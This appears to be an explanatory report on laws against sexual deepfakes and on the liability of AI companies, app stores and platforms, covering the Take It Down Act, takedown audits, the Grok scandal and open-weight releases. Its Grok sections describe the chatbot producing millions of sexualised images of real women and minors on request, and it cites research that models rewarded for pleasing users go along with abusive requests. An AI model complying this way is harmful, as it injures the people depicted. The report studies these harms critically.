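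Beck knew of no other defendants by July 2026. He concludes that the Act is useful against the most prolific offenders but doubts it will do much about a former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images.

In June 2026, the US government used the Act to seize two web addresses that carried hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared their evidence with France. French police arrested a man in Nice. A seizure can remove far more images than a prosecution, and it requires probable cause rather than a conviction.

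Australia's first sentence under its federal deepfake law was much lighter than Strahler's. In October 2026, a man who made and distributed explicit AI images of a teenage girl avoided jail after the judge found no malicious motive, according to International Business Times UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026).

### Letters and warnings

The FTC prepared for the takedown duty by writing to at least 15 large technology companies on May 11, 2026. On May 19, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to submit them. The next day, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudify tools.

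Those letters accuse the companies of lacking a removal process, not of making the images. The takedown duty concerns images that appear on a platform, so a nudify company could apparently address this complaint by adding a removal request form and still produce deepfakes. The FTC's letter also states that it isn't a formal finding that the company broke the law.

In September, the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for victims whose requests platforms had not met within 48 hours. Its public steps so far have been letters, guidance and a complaint form, and it has announced no fines. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to include Take It Down requests in their transparency reports from the day the duty began. Without such figures, outsiders can't calculate what share of valid requests platforms meet on time.

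### What 63 state laws cover

Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states, using a list that the campaign group Public Citizen had compiled by May 2026. Most of the laws punish individuals who make, request or spread sexual deepfakes. Only five, or about 8%, explicitly deal with technology companies, and they do so in different ways:

- California requires social media platforms to give users an accessible way to report the images.
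- New York lets victims seek a court order that makes a website remove them.
- Tennessee makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess software designed to make them.
- Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make them, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.
- Texas makes it a crime for an individual to create them, but includes an exemption for developers of publicly accessible AI software.

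A law's wording can decide who is liable. Tennessee's law depends on what the software was designed for, while Arkansas's depends on what someone did with it. A nudify app that nobody has used yet could therefore break only Tennessee's law, while a general image generator that a customer misuses could break only Arkansas's.

Several other states criminalise "creating" a sexual deepfake without making clear who the creator is. It could be the person who uploaded the photograph, the company running the app, the hobbyist who adapted the model, or the developer who trained it. A criminal court will probably look first at the user, because convictions usually require knowledge or intent, and only the user is certain to know who is in the photograph. But a company that advertises an app for undressing people knows how its customers will use it, even if it doesn't know whose photographs they will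 upload.

In May 2026, Minnesota banned anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture. Ding and colleagues note that the ban doesn't cover the underlying models. xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block the law in July, and Masnick (2026), who condemns nudify apps, agrees with the company that the law is far too broad.

### The right to sue, and laws in Britain and Europe

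Neither part of the Take It Down Act lets a victim sue the person who made the image. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue for fixed damages of up to $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House of Representatives didn't vote on it. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, after the Grok scandal. In a May 2026 review of the laws, Ding and colleagues still describe the Take It Down Act as the only federal law aimed at these images.

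A right to sue would help victims whose cases don't interest prosecutors. But the victim has to identify the offender and pay a lawyer, and an offender who is a teenager or an unemployed former boyfriend may have no money to pay damages.

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US: Take It Down Act, crime | Publishing or threatening to publish | In force since May 19, 2025 |
| US: Take It Down Act, duty | Removal within 48 hours of a request | In force since May 19, 2026 |
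| US: DEFIANCE Act | Victims' right to sue | Passed only by the Senate, January 2026 |
| England and Wales: Online Safety Act | Sharing or threatening to share | In force since January 31, 2024 |
| England and Wales: Data (Use and Access) Act | Creating or requesting | In force since February 2026 |
| UK: further plans | Ban on nudify tools; removal within 48 hours | Announced December 2025 and February 2026; both need further legislation |
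| EU: directive on violence against women | Making an image and then publishing it | Adopted May 2024; national laws due by June 14, 2027 |
| EU: changes to the AI Act | Ban on nudify apps | Reported start in December 2026 |

Unlike American federal law, English law covers a man who makes a deepfake of a colleague for himself, or asks someone online to make it. This matters because more than a quarter of the young makers in Thorn's small sample had never shown the picture to anyone. But an offence that takes place on one person's phone is hard to discover, so the English rule may be most useful when police have already seized the phone for another reason.

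Britain requires sites to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content without waiting for a victim to report each image. Its regulator, Ofcom, began enforcing these duties in March 2025.

The EU directive requires each member state to pass a law by June 2027 against publishing sexual deepfakes when this is likely to cause serious harm. Until then, a victim's protection depends largely on where she lives. The ban on nudify apps would apply to the tools themselves. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology website, says enforcement will reportedly begin in December 2026, so the ban has not had time to show any effect.

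### A victim's report, step by step

To report a sexual deepfake that she has only heard about, a woman first has to search for pictures of herself she would rather not see, then find the site's reporting page. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) cites research showing that reporting methods differ between major platforms, and that volunteers who tried to report this kind of abuse ran into obstacles.

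According to the National Law Review, a valid removal request under the Take It Down Act must include the victim's signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that she believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and her contact details. She doesn't have to prove who made the image. The platform still has to judge whether she is the person in it, which is harder when the body isn't hers. The FTC suggests that platforms give each request a number and send updates, but she should also save the web address, a screenshot and the time of her request, because the platform's 48 hours to remove the image start when it receives the request.

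If the platform removes the picture, it can calculate a "hash", a short code derived from the image, and compare it with the codes of new uploads. StopNCII, a system that several social networks use, works this way. Cropping or otherwise editing the picture can prevent a match, and the Act requires platforms to look only for identical copies. Each platform also has to deal only with its own site, so if the picture appears on another one, the woman has to report it again there.

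If a platform doesn't remove a victim's picture within 48 hours of her request, she can complain to the FTC. The agency can pursue the platform, but a complaint doesn't guarantee that the picture will come down.

### An audit from before the Act

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how X handled reports of nonconsensual nude images when no law required it to remove them. They generated 50 realistic nude pictures of people who don't exist and posted them from 10 accounts. Posing as the people shown, they reported half the pictures as nonconsensual nudity under X's own rules and half as copyright infringement.

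| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as nonconsensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 25 of 25, within 25 hours | 0 of 25 in three weeks |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

If X had treated each nudity report independently and removed even 11% of such images, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been about 5%. The reports may not have been independent, because they involved only five accounts, but the difference between 25 removals and 0 is too large for chance to explain.

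The researchers conclude that platforms respond to legal pressure. This is the most likely explanation, since a platform that ignores copyright notices risks liability for its users' infringements. But X also had years of practice with copyright claims, which are easier to check. X allows consensual nudity, and a moderator can't tell from a nude picture whether the person agreed to it. A new law increases the pressure on platforms but doesn't make consent easier to determine.

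Most victims of deepfakes can't make a copyright claim, because copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. A claim also requires the victim's full name and address, which a woman hiding from a former partner may not want to give.

The audit appeared at a conference in October 2026, but its data predate the Act. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the audit's lead author, Li, as saying that fast removal is the part of the Act that could work, while victims still have to find, document and report the images themselves. Repeating the audit now, on several platforms and with a 48-hour limit, would show whether the Act has changed the 0% result.

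### Finding the offender

Removing an image doesn't identify its maker. Wyss and colleagues argue that a former partner is harder to trace when he uses a deepfake, and they extend the argument to blackmail and secret photography. Blackmailers who used real intimate pictures usually had to chat with the victim first, often on two platforms, and could reveal something about themselves in each conversation. A blackmailer with a generated picture can make the threat in the first message. He still has to collect the payment, so it may become the best lead.

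Secret photography has changed even more. A man who hid a camera in a changing room might leave fingerprints or appear on security footage, but someone who uses an app to turn a holiday photograph into a fake nude doesn't have to go near the victim. The app's provider may hold other evidence, such as uploaded pictures, payment records and internet addresses, but to get it the police have to find out which app he used.

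These scenarios are also invented, and the early federal cases suggest that real offenders still make ordinary mistakes. According to Beck, the FBI identified the man from New Jersey by matching his profile picture on an adult site with his driving-licence records. But only cases that investigators solve reach court, so these cases leave out offenders careful enough to avoid being identified.

Most victims of sexual deepfakes don't report them to the police. A new offence can't help these victims unless it also leads them to think reporting is worthwhile.

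### Objections to the takedown duty

Critics fear that platforms will remove lawful material. The Act protects a platform that removes something in good faith, even if the report was wrong, and unlike copyright law, it has no procedure for the person who posted the material to object. Suppose a doubtful post is worth $10 to a platform. The platform is better off removing it if it thinks the chance of a $53,088 penalty is above about 1 in 5,300. But a site that expects the FTC never to act has no financial reason to remove anything.

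This imbalance also encourages bad-faith reports, such as ones against a sex worker's own pictures or a news photograph. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* warns that abusive requests could censor lawful sexual expression and discredit the law as a remedy for victims. It recommends that companies publish how they respond to complaints and use the data to make fewer mistakes.

Supporters answer that voluntary rules were tried and didn't work, and the audit of X supports them. In *One Year After the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, welcomes the complaint site as a formal way for survivors to report platforms that don't comply. Wrongly leaving up a sexual deepfake also does more lasting harm than wrongly removing a lawful post, because a platform can restore the post a week later but can't make people forget the deepfake. That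 is a good reason to remove first and check afterwards, but only if somebody does check. An appeal procedure and a penalty for knowingly false reports would address much of the objection without slowing removal.

The duty to remove images helps victims least when the images circulate privately. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that many spread in private groups through disappearing messages, which victims can't see and so can't report. Extending the duty to encrypted messages would require companies to inspect private conversations, and few of the Act's critics or supporters would want that for every user.

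Some services will also ignore American law because they operate abroad. The seizure in June shows that governments can sometimes reach them, but it took police from three countries, and the victims included heads of state. Victims who aren't public figures can't count on the same effort.

### Did people post fewer deepfakes?

The House passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and the best-known site for sexual deepfakes closed within a week. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether posting fell afterward by counting weekly posts on three other websites from November 2024 to September 2025.

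They needed an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so they built a "synthetic control" from sections of the same sites devoted to other kinds of pornography:

expected deepfake posts = w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …

They chose the weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) so that the sum closely matched the number of deepfake posts before the events. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual and expected numbers after the events. If the law or the closure had suppressed deepfakes on these sites, the actual number should have fallen below the expected one.

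It stayed at or above the expected number on all three sites. New posts and requests for deepfakes increased, as did the number of new contributors in some cases. The researchers conclude that users moved elsewhere and that the law didn't deter them.

The study is good evidence that passing a law didn't make people on these sites stop posting deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about the total number of posts, which could have fallen even as posts rose on these three sites, because users of the closed site may have moved there. The law's passage and the site's closure were also too close together to separate their effects. On one site, activity had started rising before either event, so something else was probably involved. Deepfake tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would increase deepfake posts but not other pornography, and the synthetic control can't remove that effect.

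The data also end more than seven months before the takedown duty began. The researchers found no sign that these sites were removing images, but American law didn't yet require them to. Nobody had been convicted under the Act either, so the study measures its effect at a time when users had little reason to fear punishment.

### What would show that a law works

The most direct evidence that a law worked would be a fall in the share of people who say someone made or shared a sexual deepfake of them, compared with places that didn't change their law. England and Wales criminalised creating these deepfakes in February 2026, while EU countries have until June 2027 to pass their own laws on publishing them. Researchers could ask people the same questions in both places every year and compare the trends.

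The surveys would have to be large. In the ten-country survey of 2023, 1.2% of adults said someone had made an intimate deepfake of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a quarter, from 1.2% to 0.9%, researchers would need about 18,000 people in each of two surveys, which is more than the 2023 survey questioned in all ten countries. Asking only about the past year would measure change better, but fewer people would answer yes, so the samples would have to be even larger.

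Repeated audits could measure how well the takedown duty works sooner and more cheaply. Researchers would report test images to many platforms, including small ones, and record how many the platforms removed within 48 hours and how many copies reappeared. They could also file false reports against their own lawful test pictures to measure wrongful removal.

Police and FTC figures are harder to interpret, because a successful law may increase complaints even as abuse falls. More victims will report abuse if they learn that reporting gets results.

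## When are the companies behind the tools responsible?

Hardly anyone disputes that a man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague is responsible for it. People disagree about the responsibility of the companies that built the model, ran the app, sold the advert or took the payment. Both sides often confuse three questions: who caused the harm, who is to blame, and who should have to prevent it or pay for it.

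### Causing harm, deserving blame and paying

A company helps cause a deepfake if the deepfake wouldn't exist without something the company did. That would include the maker of the phone camera that took the original photo, so causing harm can't be enough for blame. A company is to blame only if it also knew, or should have known, what would probably happen and could reasonably have acted differently. But a company may have to pay even if it neither caused the harm nor was to blame for it. British rules, for example, make banks refund many victims of frauds in which the banks had no part. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should often fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, and that may be someone who did nothing wrong.

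If only the perpetrator is responsible, many victims will get no remedy. The perpetrator may be anonymous, abroad, a child or unable to pay damages. There may also be too many perpetrators to sue. If dozens of strangers on a social network each ask an AI tool for one altered picture of the same woman, she would have to identify and sue each of them, and each suit would probably cost more than she recovered.

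Holding a company responsible doesn't excuse the perpetrator, because two parties can each be fully to blame for the same injury. But a company that must pay damages for its customers' crimes will also restrict what honest customers can do.

### What the terms of service settle

Companies usually assign blame in their terms of service. McGlynn and colleagues found that the policies of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, prohibit stalking and harassment and make users responsible for the output, but don't explain how the model would recognise or block such requests. A harmful answer then counts as the user's breach of the terms rather than a product failure. In early January 2026, days after people began using xAI's chatbot Grok to digitally undress women on a large scale, the social network X warned that anyone prompting it to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as other offenders,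 according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

Makers of open-weight video models rely on terms even more, although they can hardly enforce them once people have downloaded the model. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten developers and found that five forbid intimate deepfakes in their licences. For four of those five, they found no other measure against such deepfakes in the developer's reports.

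A company's terms of service are a contract with its users, so they give it grounds to ban or sue a user who breaks them, but they can't waive the rights of anyone who never agreed to them. If a woman depicted in an image has her own account, the terms can still complicate her lawsuit. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images of her. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that the terms she had accepted as a user required her to bring the case there.

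A better argument for blaming only users, which doesn't depend on contracts, is that a general tool has many uses and the person who picks an abusive one makes the decision that matters. This is much less persuasive for a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers than for a pencil or a word processor, whose maker is no longer involved when someone misuses it. The chatbot company's software carries out each request and could reject it.

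### The Grok episode

xAI had owned X since March 2025, so one business controlled the model, the chatbot and the network where its pictures appeared. Trouble was predictable. 404 Media had reported in 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in public replies, and xAI had deliberately allowed its video generator to make sexual content.

Even so, Grok wasn't a favourite tool for sexual video before the scandal. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that it accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results in their Reddit sample, and the ratio they report implies that it accounted for about 22% of the ordinary results.

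In late December, users got an easy way to alter photographs already posted on X. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) describes people using the feature on a mass scale to undress women and children. Abusers needed no app, payment or group chat. They could reply to a woman's picture with a short request, and the Grok account would post the result in the same thread, where her own followers could see it.

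Three organisations estimated the scale of Grok's sexualised image generation, all using AI to help classify the images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports the newspaper's own count and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. A republished version, *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, explains both methods. The newspaper used one model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

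| Estimate by | Images analysed | What counted | Share | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | Not scaled |
| The New York Times | 525,000, posted January 1–7 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 at random, December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million in 11 days |

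The figure of 3 million comes from a simple multiplication. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised and applied that share to all the images Grok had made:

(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a random sample that large, chance could shift the result by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more, as the range from 41% to 65% shows. Many of these pictures showed people in bikinis, so they aren't all sexual deepfakes showing nudity or a sexual act. It's also impossible to tell from an image alone whether the person in it agreed, or in some cases whether the person exists. The number of victims is unknown, because one woman could appear in many pictures.

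The estimate of about 23,000 images of children in 11 days is scaled up from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls this "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is too definite. The Center labelled the people shown as likely children, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, though even a fraction of that number would be appalling.

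Kamachee and colleagues mention a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour, from a researcher's count on January 8. This doesn't fit the Center's total, which works out to an average of about 11,400 an hour. Either 7,751 wasn't the peak or the two counts used different definitions.

### What xAI changed

The first apparent admission came from the Grok account, which posted in early January about "lapses in safeguards" that "we" were urgently fixing. The chatbot writes that account's replies, so the post isn't good evidence of what anyone at xAI thought.

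On January 9, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. It argued that this would make abusers easier to hold to account, which fits its view that the users were to blame. Critics saw the change as charging for the abuse. X added further restrictions on January 14. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* lists limits on editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and blocks on some functions in places where the content is illegal.

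The restrictions had gaps. The standalone Grok app could reportedly still undress real people in images, and 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on January 15, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit generated content still on the platform. Reuters also got Grok to produce sexualised images after telling it that the subjects hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which doesn't date the test.

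### What regulators and victims had obtained

In Britain, the regulator Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the changes of mid-January but kept the investigation open. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to block X or cut off its payments.

British law gave Ofcom much less power over the chatbot itself. Ofcom (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. The Act therefore covered pictures that Grok made and posted in threads on X, but generally not pictures that the separate Grok app made for one user. Pornographic pictures were an exception, but the main duty for those was to check the user's age, so Ofcom couldn't investigate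 the app for creating illegal images. The privacy regulator, which opened an inquiry on February 3, may have more success, because it is investigating whether xAI had a lawful basis for using people's data to make the pictures.

By mid-October Ofcom had made no finding. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some age-restricted pornography had been visible to unverified accounts, that X fixed this when told, and that the investigation would now concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom was still gathering evidence, and would then have to issue provisional findings and hear X's reply before making a final decision, although The News International describes this as a phase in which Ofcom would decide the case.

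The European Union opened its case on January 26. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network. The law requires the largest platforms to look for such risks in advance. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, the omission could itself be a breach, which is far easier to prove than fault over any one image.

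On December 3, Vergnolle still described the case as undecided. It is separate from the €120 million fine that the EU imposed on X in late 2025. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the fine concerned breaches such as misleading blue checkmarks, and that the US Justice Department is supporting X's attempt to have it annulled.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14 and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. The letter alone is not proof of wrongdoing. Private plaintiffs have brought several suits besides St. Clair's. Vergnolle cites a complaint alleging that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails", and accusations that it trained Grok on images of child abuse, but neither claim has been proven.

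xAI's January changes came faster than any other result, and before any ruling. Ofcom's enquiries, the outcry, California's investigation and temporary blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia all came within about ten days, so it isn't possible to tell which of them prompted xAI to act. The prospect of being blocked in whole countries probably mattered more than a fine that might come years later.

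### Open release and the harm it adds

xAI could restrict Grok in January because it still controlled the model. A company that has published its model's weights can't do that, so any case against it has to be about the decision to release.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a developer foreseeably contributes to abuse if it trains a realistic video model without properly filtering out sexual content, adds no lasting safeguards and then publishes the weights. Foreseeing harm isn't enough for blame, since every carmaker foresees deaths on the road, so their argument also depends on the claim that developers could have reduced the harm at a reasonable cost. They point to filtering, training that removes an ability from the model, staged release, and testing what a model can do after someone has retrained it for abuse. None of the ten developers reported doing that last test, although abusers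 mostly use retrained versions.

Defenders of open release, such as the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, answer that critics should count only the harm a release adds to what people could already do:

added harm = harm with the release − harm without it

This rule is sensible for a regulator deciding whether to restrict the next model, but it works badly for assigning blame. Suppose people use a free model to make 1,000 sexual deepfakes a month, and another company releases an equally good one. If the total stays at 1,000, the new model has added no harm, even if people use it for half of them. The older company can now make the same argument, since withdrawing its model wouldn't reduce the total either, so neither company would be responsible for any of the 1,000.

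The rule's result also depends on when a tool is released. Stable Diffusion added a great deal to what was freely available because it had no free equivalent when it came out in 2022. A small lab that publishes a slightly worse copy of a popular video model in 2026 may add almost nothing.

Kamachee and colleagues call the defenders' point the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, and reply that early releases shape what comes later. Their example is LAION-5B, the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. It came out in March 2022, and a version cleaned to remove images of child abuse followed only in August 2024. People still use models trained on the original. The example shows that mistakes last, which is a reason to be careful early, but it is weaker evidence that care still helps once models built without it are widespread.

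They don't want to ban open models, which also spread power beyond a few companies and let outsiders study safety. They accept that staged release is harder for small developers. A fair conclusion is that a developer deserves more blame when its model adds more to what abusers can already do, and when the safeguards it left out were cheaper. That would put the heaviest blame on large companies that release the most capable models without such safeguards.

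### Dangerous by design

McGlynn and colleagues argue that much chatbot abuse of women comes from how companies build and govern the products rather than from isolated misuse. For example, developers reward models for pleasing users, which makes the models likely to go along with whatever a user wants.

The Grok episode supports this up to a point. Sexual misuse was fairly ordinary in November but out of control within weeks of the release of a new editing feature, and the users can't have changed that much in a month. Imitation also played a part, because each public picture gave other people the idea, but making the replies public was also a design choice.

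A proposed British offence, dangerous deployment of an AI chatbot, would apply to a company or person that releases a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. Its proponents compare it with dangerous driving and selling unsafe food. A dangerous driver can be convicted without hitting anyone, and prosecutors could likewise rely on the state of the chatbot at release, so they would not need to show that an employee knew about any particular victim.

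The proposal has weak points. A company might not know what "all reasonable steps" requires until a court had convicted somebody. The researchers' example of harm is serious physical or psychological injury to users, but the victim of a deepfake has usually never used the chatbot, so the final wording would need to cover victims who are not users. A nudify website with an upload button may not count as a chatbot. The person who deploys an open-weight model may be a hobbyist rather than its developer. The offence therefore fits a company like xAI, which runs its own chatbot, much better than it fits the rest of the industry.

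McGlynn and colleagues also want victims to have a clear right to sue chatbot companies, and they want an AI safety law that requires risk assessments. The risk assessments may be more useful, since Ofcom's difficulty with the standalone Grok app was that British law mostly did not cover it.

### Does Section 230 protect generated images?

In the United States, a company's first defence is often Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. If someone makes a deepfake at home and posts it on a social network, the network is generally immune from private suits over the post.

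The immunity covers only information provided by somebody else, and the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information as its provider. With Grok, the user wrote the request and the face came from another person's photograph, but the model generated the body, which is what makes the picture abusive. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

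A company can argue that its software is a neutral tool that only carries out a user's wishes. In the leading case on that argument, a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 on a website for finding flatmates. It held that the site had no immunity for questions that made users state discriminatory preferences, because the site had helped develop the unlawful content. The site did have immunity for whatever users typed into an empty comment box. An image generator accepts any request, as the comment box did, but it produces the unlawful content itself, which seems more important.

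Related rulings are mostly consistent with this. In June 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit against Meta by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose face had appeared in fake investment adverts. The judge found that it was still in dispute whether Meta's advertising tools had helped create the adverts. That August, another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and not covered by the immunity. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the immunity covers generated output, and companies in the best-known chatbot cases have mostly relied on other defences.

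X would probably keep its Section 230 immunity for copies of Grok's pictures that users saved and reposted. Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal charges. If a victim defeats a Section 230 defense, it only means that a court will hear her case.

### Defective products and careless companies

She then needs a legal claim, such as product liability, where she would argue that the tool was defective because a safer design was available. She needn't be a customer, because California and many other states let bystanders sue. For example, a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes can sue the manufacturer.

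Courts have long hesitated to treat software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the point. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, similarly argues that Grok is unreasonably dangerous as designed. That argument may be harder to win, because product law developed around physical injuries and the harm from a deepfake is mostly humiliation and fear.

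Negligence asks whether the company took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand put the idea as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. For Grok, P was close to certainty after the first few days. As for B, xAI brought in its main restrictions within about three weeks of the surge, so they can't have been very hard to build. American courts usually don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove carelessness, though they may allow it as evidence that the repair was feasible. The burden also includes lost value to honest users, such as people who want to edit their own holiday pictures.

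Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. If that is established in court, it would be strong evidence on whether the company took reasonable care.

The company will also argue that the user's crime broke the chain of causation between its product and the injury. Courts tend to reject that defence when a careful company would have expected that kind of crime. After the 404 Media report, xAI would have trouble arguing that it didn't expect such misuse. The defence is more likely to succeed for the developer of an open-weight model, because several strangers may have altered the model before anyone misused it.

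### Suing the nudify business and its suppliers

Cases against dedicated nudify services are simpler, because the service they sell is undressing people in images. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had drawn 200 million visits in six months. He relied on California's ban on unlawful business practices, so he didn't have to identify any user or find a victim willing to testify. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

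That is a good result for one city's lawyers, but it didn't shrink the market much. Visits to the leading nudify sites were slightly higher in October 2025 than six months earlier.

In June 2025 Meta also sued in Hong Kong to stop a company from advertising nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram, alleging that the advertiser kept getting around its reviews. In the suit, Meta presents itself as a victim of adverts it was paid to run. A suit like this may deter one advertiser, but researchers counted more than 11,000 other such adverts in 2026.

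European regulators treat the platform's own systems as the problem, at least for fraud. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026), the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to assess the risk of scam adverts, including ones with AI-made imitations of public figures, even though the risk had barely changed over four annual reports. It wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, which would also make it harder for nudify apps to advertise. Meta can still contest the finding, and a fine could reach 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach this preliminary view, which is discouraging for anyone waiting for its decision on Grok.

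App stores and payment firms have so far faced mostly letters from public officials. Ding and colleagues note that American state attorneys general wrote to search engines and payment companies about these images. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. A September 2025 ruling may worry the stores more. In it, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 didn't protect Apple, Google and Meta from claims that they had processed payments for illegal casino apps. The judge reasoned that taking a payment isn't publishing, but allowed an immediate appeal. If that reasoning is upheld, a store that takes a share of a nudify app's subscriptions could face the same kind of claim.

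Payment firms can act faster than courts. In 2025, their pressure helped persuade the main site for adapted models to ban imitations of real people. But the same pressure can also shut out lawful adult material, and a business that loses its card payments has no court-like process for challenging the decision.

### One picture of one pupil

Suppose a 15-year-old American boy sees an advert for a nudify app on a social network, downloads it from an app store and pays by card. He uploads a classmate's portrait and sends the result to a group chat. The app runs on an open-weight model that a hobbyist adapted to generate nude images.

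| Actor | Knowledge | Power to prevent it | Profit | Legal exposure in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | Complete | Complete | None | Juvenile charges, school discipline, perhaps a civil suit |
| App operator | Knows what customers do, not to whom | High, since it can refuse every nude | Subscriptions | High on paper, low if it is hidden or abroad |
| Hobbyist | Knows what the adaptation is for | High before uploading, little after | Little or none | Unclear, as state laws rarely define a "creator" |
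| Model developer | Knows the general pattern | Some before release, almost none after | Indirect | Low, apart from Arkansas's safeguards law and untested negligence claims |
| Social network | Knows what the advert offers, if anyone checks | High | Advertising fee | Low, because Section 230 probably applies |
| App store | Has received repeated public warnings | High | Commission | Uncertain until the casino appeal ends |
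| Payment firm | Could learn the merchant's business | High for cards, none for cryptocurrency | Fee | Low |
| Chat service | None until someone reports the picture | Low beforehand | Indirect | The 48-hour takedown duty, where it applies |
| School | None until someone tells the staff | Low beforehand, high afterwards | None | A sex-discrimination claim if it knowingly does nothing |

The boy and the app operator are most clearly to blame, but the girl will probably recover the least money from them. The social network, the app store and the payment firm are the easiest companies to find. Each contributed only a little to this picture, but each could have blocked the app for thousands of boys at once. That makes them good candidates for a duty to prevent such harm, even if they deserve far less blame than the operator.

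Whether app stores should also pay damages is a harder question. Suppose a jury sets the damages at $100,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the boy, 45% to the app operator and 5% to the store. Some states make each defendant pay only its own share, so the girl might receive $5,000 from the store and nothing from anyone else. Others can make one defendant liable for the whole sum, so the store could owe $100,000 despite having only 5% of the fault. A fixed penalty for stores that keep carrying such apps after a warning would avoid both results, though the money would normally go to the state rather than the girl.

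If the boy had instead used Grok on X in early January 2026, one business would have filled most of the roles in the table. It developed the model, ran the tool, hosted the picture and, after January 9, collected the subscription fee. It could read every request and could have refused his.
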